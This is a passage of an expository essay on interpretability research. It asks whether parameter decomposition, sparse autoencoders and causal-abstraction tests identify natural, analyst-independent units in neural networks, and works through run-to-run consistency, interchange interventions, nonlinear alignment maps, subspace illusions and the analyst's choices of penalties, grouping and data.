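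Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for splitting directly, by counting how many parts of a small decomposition had more than one match in a large one. A match meant a cosine above 0.5 between output directions. For per-layer transcoders, 57.0% of the latents in the small dictionary had more than one match, compared with 2.7% of subcomponents for VPD.

VPD's figure of 2.7% is probably low partly because separate runs match poorly. A subcomponent with no match can't have several, and the average best match between seeds was 0.48 for output directions, just under the threshold of 0.5. If runs of different sizes match about as well as runs with different seeds, a large share of the subcomponents may have had no match. A more informative figure would be the share with several matches among subcomponents that have at least one.

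Bushnaq and colleagues report that the overall pattern holds for thresholds between 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.3, many more subcomponents should have a match, so poor matching is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 2.7% and 57.0%. Still, the steady count is stronger evidence against splitting because it doesn't depend on matching parts between runs.

### Agreement on a narrow task

Runs agree better when the method only has to explain a few inputs. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* describes two runs of the targeted method on the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", again using the four-layer model. The researchers matched whole subcomponents and then compared their input and output directions. Agreement was strong overall, especially for the input directions.

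The output directions of the query and key matrices were less consistent. The researchers attribute this to what they call system drift, in which the query and key directions rotate together. This leaves their dot products unchanged, so the model behaves the same. The adversary should discourage drift, because the altered keys also have to work with the model's original queries, but some seems to remain.

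The researchers also decomposed the model for each prompt separately and compared the results with the joint decomposition. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint version, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the separate versions. Eighteen matched only the "numpy" version, 19 only the "pandas" version, and 32 both. We'd expect this if the model has some parts for each library and some for Python imports in general.

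These checks are encouraging, but they are easier to pass than similar checks on a full decomposition would be. Each prompt has three tokens, and both begin with the same one, so each weight matrix receives at most five different sets of activations. The 77 subcomponents average about three per matrix. There are far fewer ways to divide up so little computation than everything the model does with ordinary text. The check with nested prompts also changes the data only slightly.

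The paper acknowledges that even two runs on the same data shouldn't be expected to give identical subcomponents. Besides drift, the reasons it lists are incomplete training, mechanisms of higher rank, merged subcomponents, and parts that produce the right output by a different method than the network uses. Only some of these would count against a decomposition.

### What agreement and disagreement can show

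A method can be perfectly repeatable and still find the wrong parts. Suppose a network has two features, with directions (1,0) and (0.6,0.8). Only one is active at a time, both are equally common, and their strengths are positive and negative equally often. Principal component analysis, whose directions have to be perpendicular, always returns (0.89,0.45) and (0.45,−0.89), apart from their signs. Two runs therefore agree perfectly, but neither direction they find is one of the features.

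This is a problem for the proposal to make consistency a goal. It's reasonable to ask researchers to report consistency, but training a method to be consistent could reward a bias unrelated to the network. Song and colleagues present high consistency as evidence of a reliable decomposition. They support this partly with experiments in which they can compare the results with the true features, but nobody can make that comparison on a real language model.

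A network could also have a definite set of features even if a quick comparison of dictionaries from different runs suggests otherwise. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial examples, SAEs had 160 latents to describe 80 true features. They scored 0.95 for recovering the true features but only 0.77 for agreement with each other. Song and colleagues explain that when there are spare latents, several may match the same feature well, and different runs can select different ones. The recovery score also uses only the 80 best-matching latents, while the agreement score includes all 160.

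Poor optimisation explains some of the disagreement between runs, since SAEs trained for longer overlap more. It may also explain some of the disagreement between VPD runs, since strong attacks still break the published decomposition. Runs that haven't found a good decomposition could easily differ even if only one good decomposition exists.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have "an entire space of optimal parameter components", all equally faithful to it, rather than one true set of mechanisms. Their reason is that neural networks are typically degenerate, meaning that many weight settings work equally well, which makes it easier for training to find one of them. They say that consistency across runs is desirable, other things being equal, but that faithfulness is probably closer to what researchers want.

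VPD decomposes a single network whose weights are already fixed, so the existence of other good networks doesn't by itself mean that this one can be divided in many ways. But weights that have no effect on the output could leave the boundaries between its parts undetermined. For example, if a matrix's inputs always have zero as their second coordinate, a subcomponent that reads along (1,1) gets the same number from every input as one that reads along (1,−1), although the two directions are perpendicular and have a cosine similarity of zero. The subcomponents must add up to the matrix, but that fixes only their total for the unused coordinate, not how that total is divided among them.

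This kind of degeneracy is fairly harmless to the idea of natural units. Two runs could have a low mean max cosine similarity and still assign the same functions to the same parts, so an analyst could ignore the unused directions and treat the runs as one decomposition. It would be much more serious if the runs differed on which parts the network needs for which inputs, and both decompositions passed the same strict ablations. Mean max cosine similarity can't distinguish these cases, because it compares directions regardless of how the network uses them. Comparing the tokens on which each subcomponent matters would be a better test.

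## Do causal tests single out one account of a network?

An intervention tests what each part of a network does, which a comparison of directions does not. It should distinguish parts that the network uses from parts that only correlate with a concept. If only one account of the network passed every such test, there would be good reason to consider the parts it identifies natural units.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes a common theory for these tests. An analyst writes an algorithm that might explain the network and matches each of the algorithm's variables to part of the network's activations. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a variable always has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

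### Two scores and one intervention, step by step

A circuit is a subset of a network's neurons and connections. To test one, researchers remove everything else and compare its answers $S(x)$ with the full network's answers $g(x)$ over a set of inputs $X$:

$$
\text{circuit error}=1-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf 1\big[S(x)=g(x)\big]
$$

The bracket equals 1 when the answers agree and 0 when they don't, so a perfect circuit has an error of zero. Such a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but the score doesn't show what its neurons compute.

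An interchange intervention tests that, using two inputs called the base and the source. The researcher runs the network on the source $s$, records the activations matched to one variable, and copies them into a run on the base $b$. In the algorithm, the researcher likewise gives the variable its source value and takes everything else from the base. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of input pairs for which the algorithm and the network then give the same answer:

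$$
\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b,s\in X}\mathbf 1\big[A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b)=N_{H\leftarrow H(s)}(b)\big]
$$

Here $V$ is the variable in the algorithm $A$, and $H$ stands for the matching activations in the network $N$.

The following example adapts a hand-built network from Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The network receives two pairs of inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer yes if both pairs match or both differ. The proposed algorithm first works out $B_1$, whether $x_1=x_2$, and $B_2$, whether $x_3=x_4$. It answers yes if $B_1$ and $B_2$ are equal. The network's first hidden layer is

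$$
h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_3-x_4),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_4-x_3)
$$

With $p=h_1+h_2$ and $q=h_3+h_4$, the remaining layers compute

$$
y=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p-q|-0.99\,(p+q)\big)
$$

where zero means yes and a positive number means no.

In the base input (1,1,0,0), both pairs match, so all four activations are 0 and the network outputs yes. In the source input (1,0,0,0), the first pair differs, so $h_1=1$ and $h_2=0$. If the analyst matches $B_1$ to $h_1$ and $h_2$ together, copying their source values into the base run gives $p=1$, $q=0$ and $y=0.01$, and the network outputs no. The algorithm also outputs no, because $B_1$ becomes false while $B_2$ stays true. The network and the algorithm agree on all 256 pairs of base and source inputs, so the IIA is 1.

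Matching $B_1$ to $h_1$ alone doesn't work. With (0,1,0,0) as the source, $h_1$ is 0, so copying it changes nothing and the network still outputs yes when the algorithm outputs no. Over all pairs, the IIA falls to 11/16, or about 69%.

### Counting every account of a tiny network

A causal test can reject a wrong account, but it singles out the right one only if every rival fails. Méloux, Portet and colleagues checked whether the rivals fail in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every candidate. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, learned XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

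They first ran every possible circuit on its own and kept the 85 with zero error. They then looked for readings of each circuit in which every neuron stands for a logic gate, such as "A or B", and its activations fall into separate ranges for 0 and 1. They found an average of 535.8 such readings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting from two formulas for XOR and trying to match their intermediate steps to every group of neurons in a network with only six hidden neurons. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 1, including some for each formula, so neither the algorithm nor its location was unique.

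Widening each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of accounts from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. These medians exclude networks in which a search found nothing. The circuit figures are lower bounds because the researchers skipped the largest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with perfect IIA, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

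Training on several tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of accounts. When a network had to compute up to four gates at once with the same hidden neurons, the number fell significantly in both searches. Adding a fifth and sixth gate made no further significant difference. The researchers had expected a drop because they thought a network with more tasks would use its neurons more efficiently. Other changes to training had mixed effects. Noise in the inputs, for example, nearly halved the number of perfect circuits but more than doubled the total number of readings.

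They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers. They take this as a sign that the problem doesn't disappear with scale, but the evidence is weak because the layers they searched had only three neurons each, like the XOR network, even though the early layers had 128 each.

### Do the accounts disagree about the parts?

These counts probably overstate the disagreement. The circuit search allowed unnecessary connections, so a perfect circuit with a harmless connection added counts as another perfect circuit. Some of the interpretations also differ only in how they divide up a neuron's activations.

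One XOR network that Méloux and colleagues describe shows how this happens. They list 24 readings of one of its circuits. Half treat a certain neuron as "not both inputs", and the other half treat it as "neither input". Both work because, according to the listed thresholds, the neuron's activation is at one extreme when neither input is on, at the other when both are, and in between when only one is. An analyst who allows each neuron just two values has to put the boundary on one side of the middle level or the other. An analyst who let the neuron stand for the number of inputs that are on would not have to choose.

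Interventions settled this question. In the same network, four of 56 formulas for XOR passed the interchange test, with 12 matches among them. All 12 assign "A and B", or its negation, to that same neuron, and "A or B", or its negation, to one or both of the other two neurons in the layer. Two of the four formulas are the same calculation with 0 and 1 swapped at the intermediate steps. The accounts that passed therefore largely agree about the first layer, but they differ in how later neurons combine its results and in which of two similar neurons they assign a step to.

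This is only one network, and the one with 159 matches may be less orderly. But it shows that a network can have thousands of accounts without having thousands of rival sets of units. Anyone defending natural units would want to group the accounts that use the same parts and count the groups.

### When any algorithm fits any network

The interchange tests above matched variables to whole neurons. In superposition, features don't line up with neurons, so researchers usually pass the activations through an alignment map first. This is an invertible function $\phi$ that re-expresses the activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates and then undoes the map:

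$$
h'=\phi^{-1}\big(\text{coordinates of }\phi(h_b)\text{, with the chosen ones taken from }\phi(h_s)\big)
$$

Distributed alignment search trains the map to make the network match the algorithm under these swaps. The usual version allows only rotations. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) classes the method's results, like those of SAEs and principal component analysis, as linear features, whose values come from projecting activations onto a line. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear features.

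Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved what happens if $\phi$ can be any invertible function. They assume that:

- the possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are;
- different inputs produce different activations at every layer;
- at every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer;
- the network's neurons can be grouped in an order that fits the algorithm's steps;
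- the network solves the task.

Under these conditions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, as long as the interventions copy values from runs on real inputs.

The reason is roughly that different inputs produce different activations, so the map can write anything that depends on the input into a chosen coordinate, including any variable of any algorithm. If a swap creates a combination of coordinates that no real input produces, the map can send that combination to activations that lead to the answer the algorithm requires. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, much as the choice of labels did for the rock with a clock and a dial.

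Maps of this kind can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used texts that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and then describe Kristi giving something to someone. The model should predict "Juana". The algorithm's one intermediate variable recorded the order in which the names appeared. With a reversible neural network as the map, the IIA was perfect or nearly perfect on untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. These models couldn't do the task at all, so the result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves it.

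Simpler maps were more informative. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most complex map had a nearly perfect IIA at every stage of training, including before then. Linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. The complex maps also failed when the test texts used names that weren't in the map's own training data. They had apparently learned facts about particular names, which a general account of the model shouldn't need.

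The choice of map can also change where a computation appears to happen. In a small network trained on a version of the two-pairs task, linear maps found the algorithm's variables much less reliably in the third layer than in the earlier ones. With nonlinear maps, that difference disappeared.

### Simple maps can mislead too

Causal tests can mislead even when only simple maps are allowed. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that swapping activations along a single direction can have the intended effect by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

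Three neurons are enough to produce this illusion. Let the input $x$ be 1 or −1, with

$$
h_1=x,\qquad h_2=x,\qquad h_3=0,\qquad y=h_1+2h_3
$$

The output depends on the input only through $h_1$. The neuron $h_2$ carries the same information but has no effect on the output, while $h_3$ could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we swap activations along the direction $(0,1,1)/\sqrt2$, with $x=1$ as the base and $x=-1$ as the source. The activations change from (1,1,0) to (1,0,−1), and the output changes from 1 to −1, as it would if we had swapped the real feature, $h_1$. But the direction doesn't involve $h_1$. The swap changes $h_3$ based on the information in $h_2$, and $h_3$ then changes the output.

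Makelov and colleagues found this effect in the task with two names and in factual recall, and they argue that it should be common. They don't reject this kind of intervention altogether, and they present a case where it succeeds, using a feature that earlier work had located by hand. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Wu and colleagues replied that an intervention isn't necessarily wrong just because it involves directions that later layers ignore. That seems right, since the true direction of variation in the three-neuron network, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, also includes the unused $h_2$.

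*Parasite Features* extends the problem to directions the network does use. Suppose $h_2$ holds the gender of a sentence's subject and $h_3$ controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. The same arithmetic can link them, so that copying a woman's gender into a sentence about a man makes the model give "are" a higher probability than "is". Sutter and colleagues trained maps that produced this effect in Pythia 1B, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one. Each map rotated the activations and then applied an invertible linear map to just two coordinates, so it was barely more flexible than a rotation.

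The same maps also supported a more plausible algorithm. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a published benchmark suggested that it might use a variable for carrying the one. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the slightly more flexible maps succeeded. When the researchers removed the two dimensions that the map had found, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The researchers acknowledge that a backup elsewhere in the model could have hidden some of the damage.

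Moving activations within the two dimensions provided further evidence. Inputs with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the output changed along the other. For ordinary subject-verb agreement, which the model does perform, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs.

They also prove in general that if one direction separates two groups of inputs clearly enough, and another controls the output, some invertible linear map will link the two directions, whether or not the network links them. Under stricter conditions, a rotation will also link them.

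### Is a limit on maps a fact about networks?

Geiger and colleagues define running an algorithm relative to the maps the analyst allows. They illustrate the difficulty with a second circuit for the two-pairs task, which computes $B_1$, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, and never stores $B_2$. An analyst can still recover $B_2$, because it is true exactly when $B_1$ equals the final answer. With this relabelling, the circuit counts as running the original algorithm. But to intervene on $B_1$, the analyst must then rewrite the rule that produces the answer, whereas in the original they would change only a stored value. Geiger and colleagues think the choice of allowed maps should depend partly on what we want from explanations.

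Some facts favour linear maps. Later layers read activations through matrices, so they can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger and colleagues knew of no large pretrained language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. In their 2025 paper, Sutter and colleagues also leaned towards linear maps, because the maps' success roughly followed the model's own performance, but they admitted that they couldn't justify this formally.

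The case for allowing only rotations is weaker. Rescaling a network's ReLU neurons can leave its function unchanged but make perpendicular directions no longer perpendicular. An intervention that needed only a rotation before the rescaling may then need a more general linear map. Allowing only linear maps reflects a hypothesis about networks that has some evidence behind it, but allowing only rotations is partly the analyst's choice. The carry variable shows that this choice can decide whether an algorithm passes the test.

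### Harder tests, or several answers

Researchers could instead require an account to pass harder tests. Tests on new names exposed the overfitted maps, and ablation cast doubt on the carry variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself determine where the network represents each variable, and calls for a separate block of coordinates for each concept. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for every part that an explanation leaves out. They doubt that simplicity alone would identify the correct account, since an account with one extra neuron may still be correct.

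Harder tests eliminate some false accounts, but they may not leave exactly one. Perhaps researchers should accept several. Méloux and colleagues compare the situation to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms and make the same predictions. If the aim is to predict or control a network, either of two such accounts will do. Accepting several accounts would be a serious concession for someone who believes in natural units, unless the accounts shared most of their parts, as they did in the small XOR network.

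### Does removal in any combination help?

Parameter decomposition avoids some of these problems. Its components must add up to the network's own weights, so there is no alignment map that could perform the computation instead. The illusions above arise from copying information from another input, which removing a component doesn't do. The theorem about arbitrary maps therefore doesn't directly apply. Many of the perfect XOR circuits might also fail the stricter test, because they only had to work with everything else removed.

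But the demand that an analyst can remove unneeded weights in any combination doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Consider a network with a spare copy of one neuron:

$$
h_1=x,\qquad h_2=x,\qquad y=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-h_1-h_2)
$$

where $x$ is 0 or 1. The output equals $x$, and it stays correct if we remove all or part of either neuron's incoming weight, provided that we keep the other. An analyst can therefore call the weight into $h_1$ needed and the weight into $h_2$ unneeded, or the reverse. Treating both weights as a single component also works. Whichever description we choose, the components add up to the weights, the input $x=1$ needs only one of them, and every permitted removal leaves the output exactly right.

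We would choose the single component if we preferred fewer components overall, and separate ones if we preferred components that involve fewer neurons. It is also reasonable to describe the network as having two mechanisms, one of them a backup, but that requires a different definition of "needed", which counts a part as needed if it would matter once its backup failed.

The example shows that ties are possible, but not that they are common in trained networks. Repeating the XOR experiment with parameter decompositions would help show how common they are. Weights can be split in a continuous range of ways, so researchers couldn't list every candidate the way Méloux and colleagues did. But they could search from many starting points, keep only the decompositions that pass the test for every combination of removals, and check whether these differ in which weights they identify as necessary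 for each input.

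## Which choices remain with the analyst?

Parameter decomposition leaves the analyst fewer choices than most methods do. The parts must add up to the network's own weights, and the network must still behave the same when unneeded parts are removed in combination. Giving VPD spare subcomponents barely changes how many it uses, whereas enlarging an SAE's dictionary changes which features it finds. Of the current methods, parameter decomposition is probably the most likely to find units that don't depend on the analyst's choices. But the analyst still has to decide what counts as simple, when to treat several subcomponents as one component, how much robustness to demand, how much error to accept and which inputs to include.

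### What counts as simple

The minimum description length principle holds that the best description of data is the shortest one. (Dennett's test for real patterns relies on a similar idea.) *Interpretability in Parameter Space* applies the principle to a network's mechanisms. A neuron-by-neuron account of a network is perfectly accurate but, according to the paper, needlessly long. The researchers chose their criteria for components to get a shorter account.

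The principle leaves the analyst to choose what to describe and how to measure the description's length. An SAE gives a short description of activations by listing which latents are active and how strongly. VPD gives a short description of the weights that matter on each input. In the 2026 paper, Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that researchers ultimately want a short description of the computation itself, including what happens at the nonlinearities. They say the length they minimise is only a proxy for this. They have no reason to think their penalties are the best choice, and they regard finding a general measure of a component's simplicity as an open problem.

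The proxy has changed with each version of the method, from a penalty on rank in APD, to rank-one pieces in SPD, to VPD's added frequency penalty. The ping pong superposition construction shows why rank-one pieces weren't enough. It fits 64 rank-one circuits, only one of them active at a time, into layers 21 neurons wide. The circuits in each group of eight share exactly the same origin neurons or target neurons, so their sum is also a rank-one matrix. The network needs this merged matrix whenever it needs any of the eight circuits.

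Suppose each circuit is active on 10 tokens. Eight merged pieces, each needed on 80 tokens, add 640 to the importance count, and so do 64 separate pieces needed on 10 tokens each. The importance penalty is therefore the same whether or not VPD separates the pieces. The frequency penalty is about 4,060 for the merged pieces and 2,210 for the separate ones, so it pushes VPD to separate them.

In this ideal case, any positive weight on the frequency penalty is enough. But the analyst still has to choose to include the penalty, and Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at its form largely by trial and error. They also argue for it theoretically. Errors in a frequently used piece do damage on more tokens, so the piece has to be stored more precisely, and the number of extra bits grows with the logarithm of how often it is used. This argument assumes that a small error does about the same damage in every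 piece, and on every token where the network needs that piece.

The same penalty could also divide something that looks like one mechanism. The following toy case is not from the VPD paper. Suppose that a matrix reads whether a token belongs to a date, which is the first coordinate of its input. The other two coordinates mark American and European formats, and the matrix ignores them. If the only dates in the data are (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), we can split the direction that the matrix reads:

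$$
(1,0,0)=\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-\tfrac12\right)+\left(\tfrac12,-\tfrac12,\tfrac12\right)
$$

The original matrix can be split into two pieces that add up to it. The first returns 1 for American dates and 0 for European ones, and the second does the reverse. For any given date, an analyst can remove any amount of the piece that returns 0 without changing the output. This split lowers the frequency penalty because each piece affects the output on only some of the dates, even though the original matrix treats the two formats alike.

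This example is fragile. A date in neither format would need both pieces, and a format marker weaker than the date feature would leave the piece that should be idle slightly active. Exact cases may therefore be rare in real networks, and VPD's steady count of pieces suggests that it doesn't split everything it could. Still, a penalty that correctly separates the ping pong circuits can also create a division that isn't in the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues list the penalty's strength among the settings that usually need adjusting for a new model, and warn that setting it too low tends to produce fewer pieces, each with several unrelated roles.

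### When two pieces form one component

To assemble VPD's pieces into components, Bushnaq and colleagues look for the grouping with the lowest cost:

$$
\text{cost}=\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i)
$$

Here $k$ is the number of components, and $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which the network needs at least one piece of component $i$. The rank $r_i$ is, in practice, the number of pieces in the component. Naming one of $k$ components takes $\log_2 k$ bits. The term $\alpha r_i$ adds $\alpha$ for each piece an analyst has to inspect when the component is involved. Merging two pieces reduces the bits needed for names, but the analyst then has to inspect both pieces even when the network needs only one.

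Suppose the network needs each of two pieces on 100 tokens, and the decomposition has 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits. With $\alpha=10$, describing the pieces separately takes 2 × 100 × (10 + 10) = 4,000 bits. If the network needs the second piece on 80% of the tokens where it needs the first, it needs at least one of them on 120 tokens. Describing a merged component then takes 120 × (10 + 20) = 3,600 bits, so merging gives a shorter description. If the overlap is only 50%, the network needs the merged component on 150 tokens, which takes 4,500 bits, so the pieces stay separate.

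More generally, let $c$ be the share of the first piece's tokens on which the network also needs the second. If the network needs both pieces equally often and $k$ is large, merging lowers the cost when

$$
\alpha<\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}
$$

For $k=1{,}024$, the threshold is 20 when $c=0.8$ and 5 when $c=0.5$. The number of units therefore depends on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | Pair with $c=0.8$ | Pair with $c=0.5$ | Total units |
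|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One unit | One unit | 2 |
| 10 | One unit | Two units | 3 |
| 25 | Two units | Two units | 4 |

The analyst has to choose $\alpha$, because nobody can measure it in the network. This choice determines how much two pieces must overlap to count as one component. Bushnaq and colleagues offer the rule as a guide to choosing $\alpha$. They say they did not vary it "particularly carefully", because most pieces were fairly easy to interpret without grouping.

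The threshold also depends on $k$. With $\alpha=15$, a pair with $c=0.8$ would be one unit among 1,024 components but two units among 77, where the threshold is about 12.5. So whether two pieces count as one unit can depend on how many unrelated components the analyst has found, which is odd if belonging together is a fact about the two pieces.

The grouping rule also counts two pieces as overlapping only when both are needed at the same token. The query and key pieces of an induction head might never be needed at the same position, in which case the rule wouldn't group them, even though neither could do the job alone. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A rule that counted overlaps between positions could group the same pieces into different components.

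### How much robustness to demand

If a decomposition only has to work when all the unneeded parts are removed together, an analyst can pass off a lookup table as a set of mechanisms. But requiring it to work under every combination of removals can rule out decompositions that seem perfectly good.

Superposition makes the strictest test hard to pass. When a network has more circuits than neurons, the idle circuits still add a little noise to the output. Most of this noise cancels, but an adversary can remove just the circuits that push the output in one direction, so that the remaining noise no longer cancels. To pass the test, an analyst would have to count many of these circuits as needed on every input, although the network hardly uses them. The gap between typical and worst-case noise also grows with the number of circuits, so complete robustness may be even less realistic in larger models.

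Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer. They propose judging robustness by the removals someone might realistically want to make, and the data on which they would make them. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology could remove the subcomponents that matter only for biology. The decomposition is robust enough if the model then behaves normally on other subjects. A combination of removals that exploits noise in one sentence matters much less, because someone editing the model is unlikely to choose it and it would probably disrupt only that sentence.

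This is a reasonable standard for editing a model, but it makes the list of needed parts depend partly on the analyst's plans. Bushnaq and colleagues concede that idle circuits are somewhat involved in the output, so an account that omits them is "mostly" faithful. Someone planning more drastic edits could demand more robustness and get a longer list. A realist can fairly reply that the network determines how much each circuit contributes, and that the analyst chooses only the cutoff.

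However, the robustness test also depends on grouping. Suppose one piece raises the output by 0.5 and another lowers it by 0.5. If they are tested separately, both count as needed, because removing either one changes the output. Grouping them into a single component makes that component count as idle, because removing both together leaves the output unchanged. VPD tests the pieces before grouping them. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that this is stricter than testing finished components, but they don't know whether it causes serious problems in practice.

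### How much error to accept

The analyst also has to trade accuracy against the number of parts. VPD mostly classifies a subcomponent as needed or not needed on a given input, although effects on the output range from large to negligible. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a future version could instead predict the error tolerance at which each subcomponent becomes needed. The analyst could then adjust the tolerance to get a short, rough account of a computation or a long, accurate one from the same subcomponents.

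The analyst currently sets this trade-off during training, when the choice can change the parts. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues varied the weight on the importance penalty for the toy network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. With a suitable weight, the matrix leading into the neurons divided into 100 pieces, one per function. The matrix leading out divided into 50 pieces that were all active together, so the researchers treated it as a single component of rank 50. When the weight was too low, several pieces of the first matrix were active for the same function, and when the weight was too high, the second matrix broke into roughly one piece per function.

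APD had also divided the second matrix into about 100 parts, so two methods with the same stated aims found different numbers of mechanisms in it, one and about 100. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD's result is more accurate and attribute APD's to a poor choice of how many components to keep active.

They have some evidence for this beyond a preference for their newer method. SPD reproduced each neuron's contribution more closely than APD did, and its components avoided a fault in some of APD's, which partly represented a second function. SPD's extra splitting at high weights also came with large reconstruction errors. The 2026 paper reports that this splitting largely disappears after a change to how the method handles gradients. So at least some of the dependence on settings came from training faults that researchers could detect and repair.

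Bushnaq and colleagues also argue that, in an ideal setting, any positive weight on the importance penalty would make the desired decomposition the best one. That setting has no sampling noise in training, unlimited numerical precision, and idle mechanisms that have no effect on the output. The last condition fails whenever circuits in superposition add noise, as they probably do in language models. In that case, the weight determines how large an effect must be to count.

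### Which inputs to include

The analyst's choice of data can change which of a network's parts a decomposition finds without changing the parts themselves. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* reports a decomposition of the 100-function network that targeted only three of its inputs. This decomposition found three pieces in the first matrix, one for each targeted input, and a full decomposition also finds one piece per input.

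In other cases, the choice of data leads the analysis to find only a piece of a part. The same paper revisits the toy network with five features, two dimensions and an identity matrix in the middle. When the researchers targeted one feature, they found a rank-one piece of the identity that passed on that feature's direction, but they recovered the whole rank-two matrix when they targeted three. The first result is correct for that feature, but nothing in the piece shows that it belongs to a larger mechanism.

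A similar effect may explain some of the gap between the targeted and full decompositions of the two Python prompts. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* advises choosing data that splits the components of interest "at the desired granularity". This advice is sound for someone with a particular task, but it leaves the level of detail to the analyst.

The analyst also chooses the mixture of text, which affects the result because the frequency penalty and the grouping cost both count tokens. Suppose that a pair of pieces has $c=0.8$ on computer code and $c=0.5$ on prose. With $\alpha=10$ and 1,024 components, an analyst who uses code counts the pair as one unit, and an analyst who uses prose counts it as two. For a mixture, the answer changes at $c=2/3$. An analyst might use the training data as a neutral choice, since it shaped the weights, but someone studying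 how a model behaves in conversation could have good reason to use a different mixture.

### Do the settings reveal parts or create them?

A realist can compare these settings to a microscope's magnification. It shows a tissue at low power and the tissue's cells at high power, but changing it doesn't create the cells. On this view, a network may have structure at several scales, and its natural units are the parts that stay the same across a wide range of settings.

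Under the grouping rule, how much the analyst's choice of $\alpha$ matters depends on how the values of $c$ are distributed. Suppose the network needs some pairs of pieces together almost always ($c$ of at least 0.99) and the rest almost never ($c$ of at most 0.05). With 1,024 components and pieces used equally often, the analyst can choose any $\alpha$ from about 0.3 to 495 and get the same decision on every pair. If the values of $c$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, almost any change in $\alpha$ merges some pairs into single units or splits them apart. Researchers could check which case is closer to the truth for the published decomposition by plotting its overlaps, without training anything new.

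A sceptic could answer that the method might create this gap. VPD penalises frequent use, so it may produce pieces with little overlap whatever the network is like. The microscope comparison also holds only if views at different magnifications fit together, as when the cells seen at high power make up the tissue seen at low power. If the settings create the parts, a part found at one setting might instead overlap with fragments of several parts found at another, as the axis and diagonal splits of the identity matrix do.

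To tell these views apart, researchers would need to decompose one trained model many times while varying the weights on the importance and frequency penalties, the strength of the adversary, the value of $\alpha$ and the mixture of text. They would need several random seeds at each setting to separate the effect of the setting from variation between runs. They should also hold every decomposition to the same accuracy and robustness tests, so that failed runs don't count as rival answers. They should compare parts by the tokens they are needed for and the effects of removing them, as well as by direction.

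The realist expects plateaus, which are ranges of settings over which the parts hardly change. From one plateau to the next, a coarse part should divide into finer parts that add up to it. The sceptic expects the boundaries between parts to shift as the settings change, even among decompositions that pass the tests equally well, so that parts found at different settings overlap without one containing the other. The result could well be mixed, with some parts of the network stable and others not.

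No published study appears to have run this sweep. The closest is the test of VPD's capacity, in which the number of parts in use stayed flat but the directions found at different capacities had low similarity. Bushnaq and colleagues say that the number also stayed flat in every other model they decomposed, despite extensive changes to the settings. The SPD experiment varied the importance weight, but only in a toy network whose parts the researchers thought they already knew.

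The main obstacle is that full VPD runs with identical settings but different seeds differ so much that a further difference caused by the settings would be hard to detect. Targeted decompositions would be a better place to start, because they take less compute and two runs on the Python prompts agreed well. If the parts found for even those two short completions varied widely with the penalties, the realist would have little reason to expect the parts found for the whole model to be more stable.

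## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same units?

Most of the evidence so far comes from decomposing one trained network in different ways. Researchers can also train several networks separately and check whether they develop the same units. If they do, the units are unlikely to be accidents of one training run or one analysis, although shared data or a shared bias in the method could also produce the agreement.

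### Matching neurons and features

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four image-recognition networks with the same architecture and data but different random starting weights. All four had similar accuracy (58.65% to 58.84%). For each neuron in one network, the researchers found the neuron in another network whose activations correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, these correlations ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 1, so some neurons had almost perfect counterparts while others had only weak ones.

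Some matches became much worse when the researchers required a different partner for each neuron. The researchers suggest that two networks may cover the same region of activation space with different numbers of neurons. If one network uses six neurons for faces and another uses five, one of the six has no partner. They also found that networks share low-dimensional subspaces but not the particular directions within them. Gerasimov and colleagues saw signs of the same pattern in repeated SAE runs.

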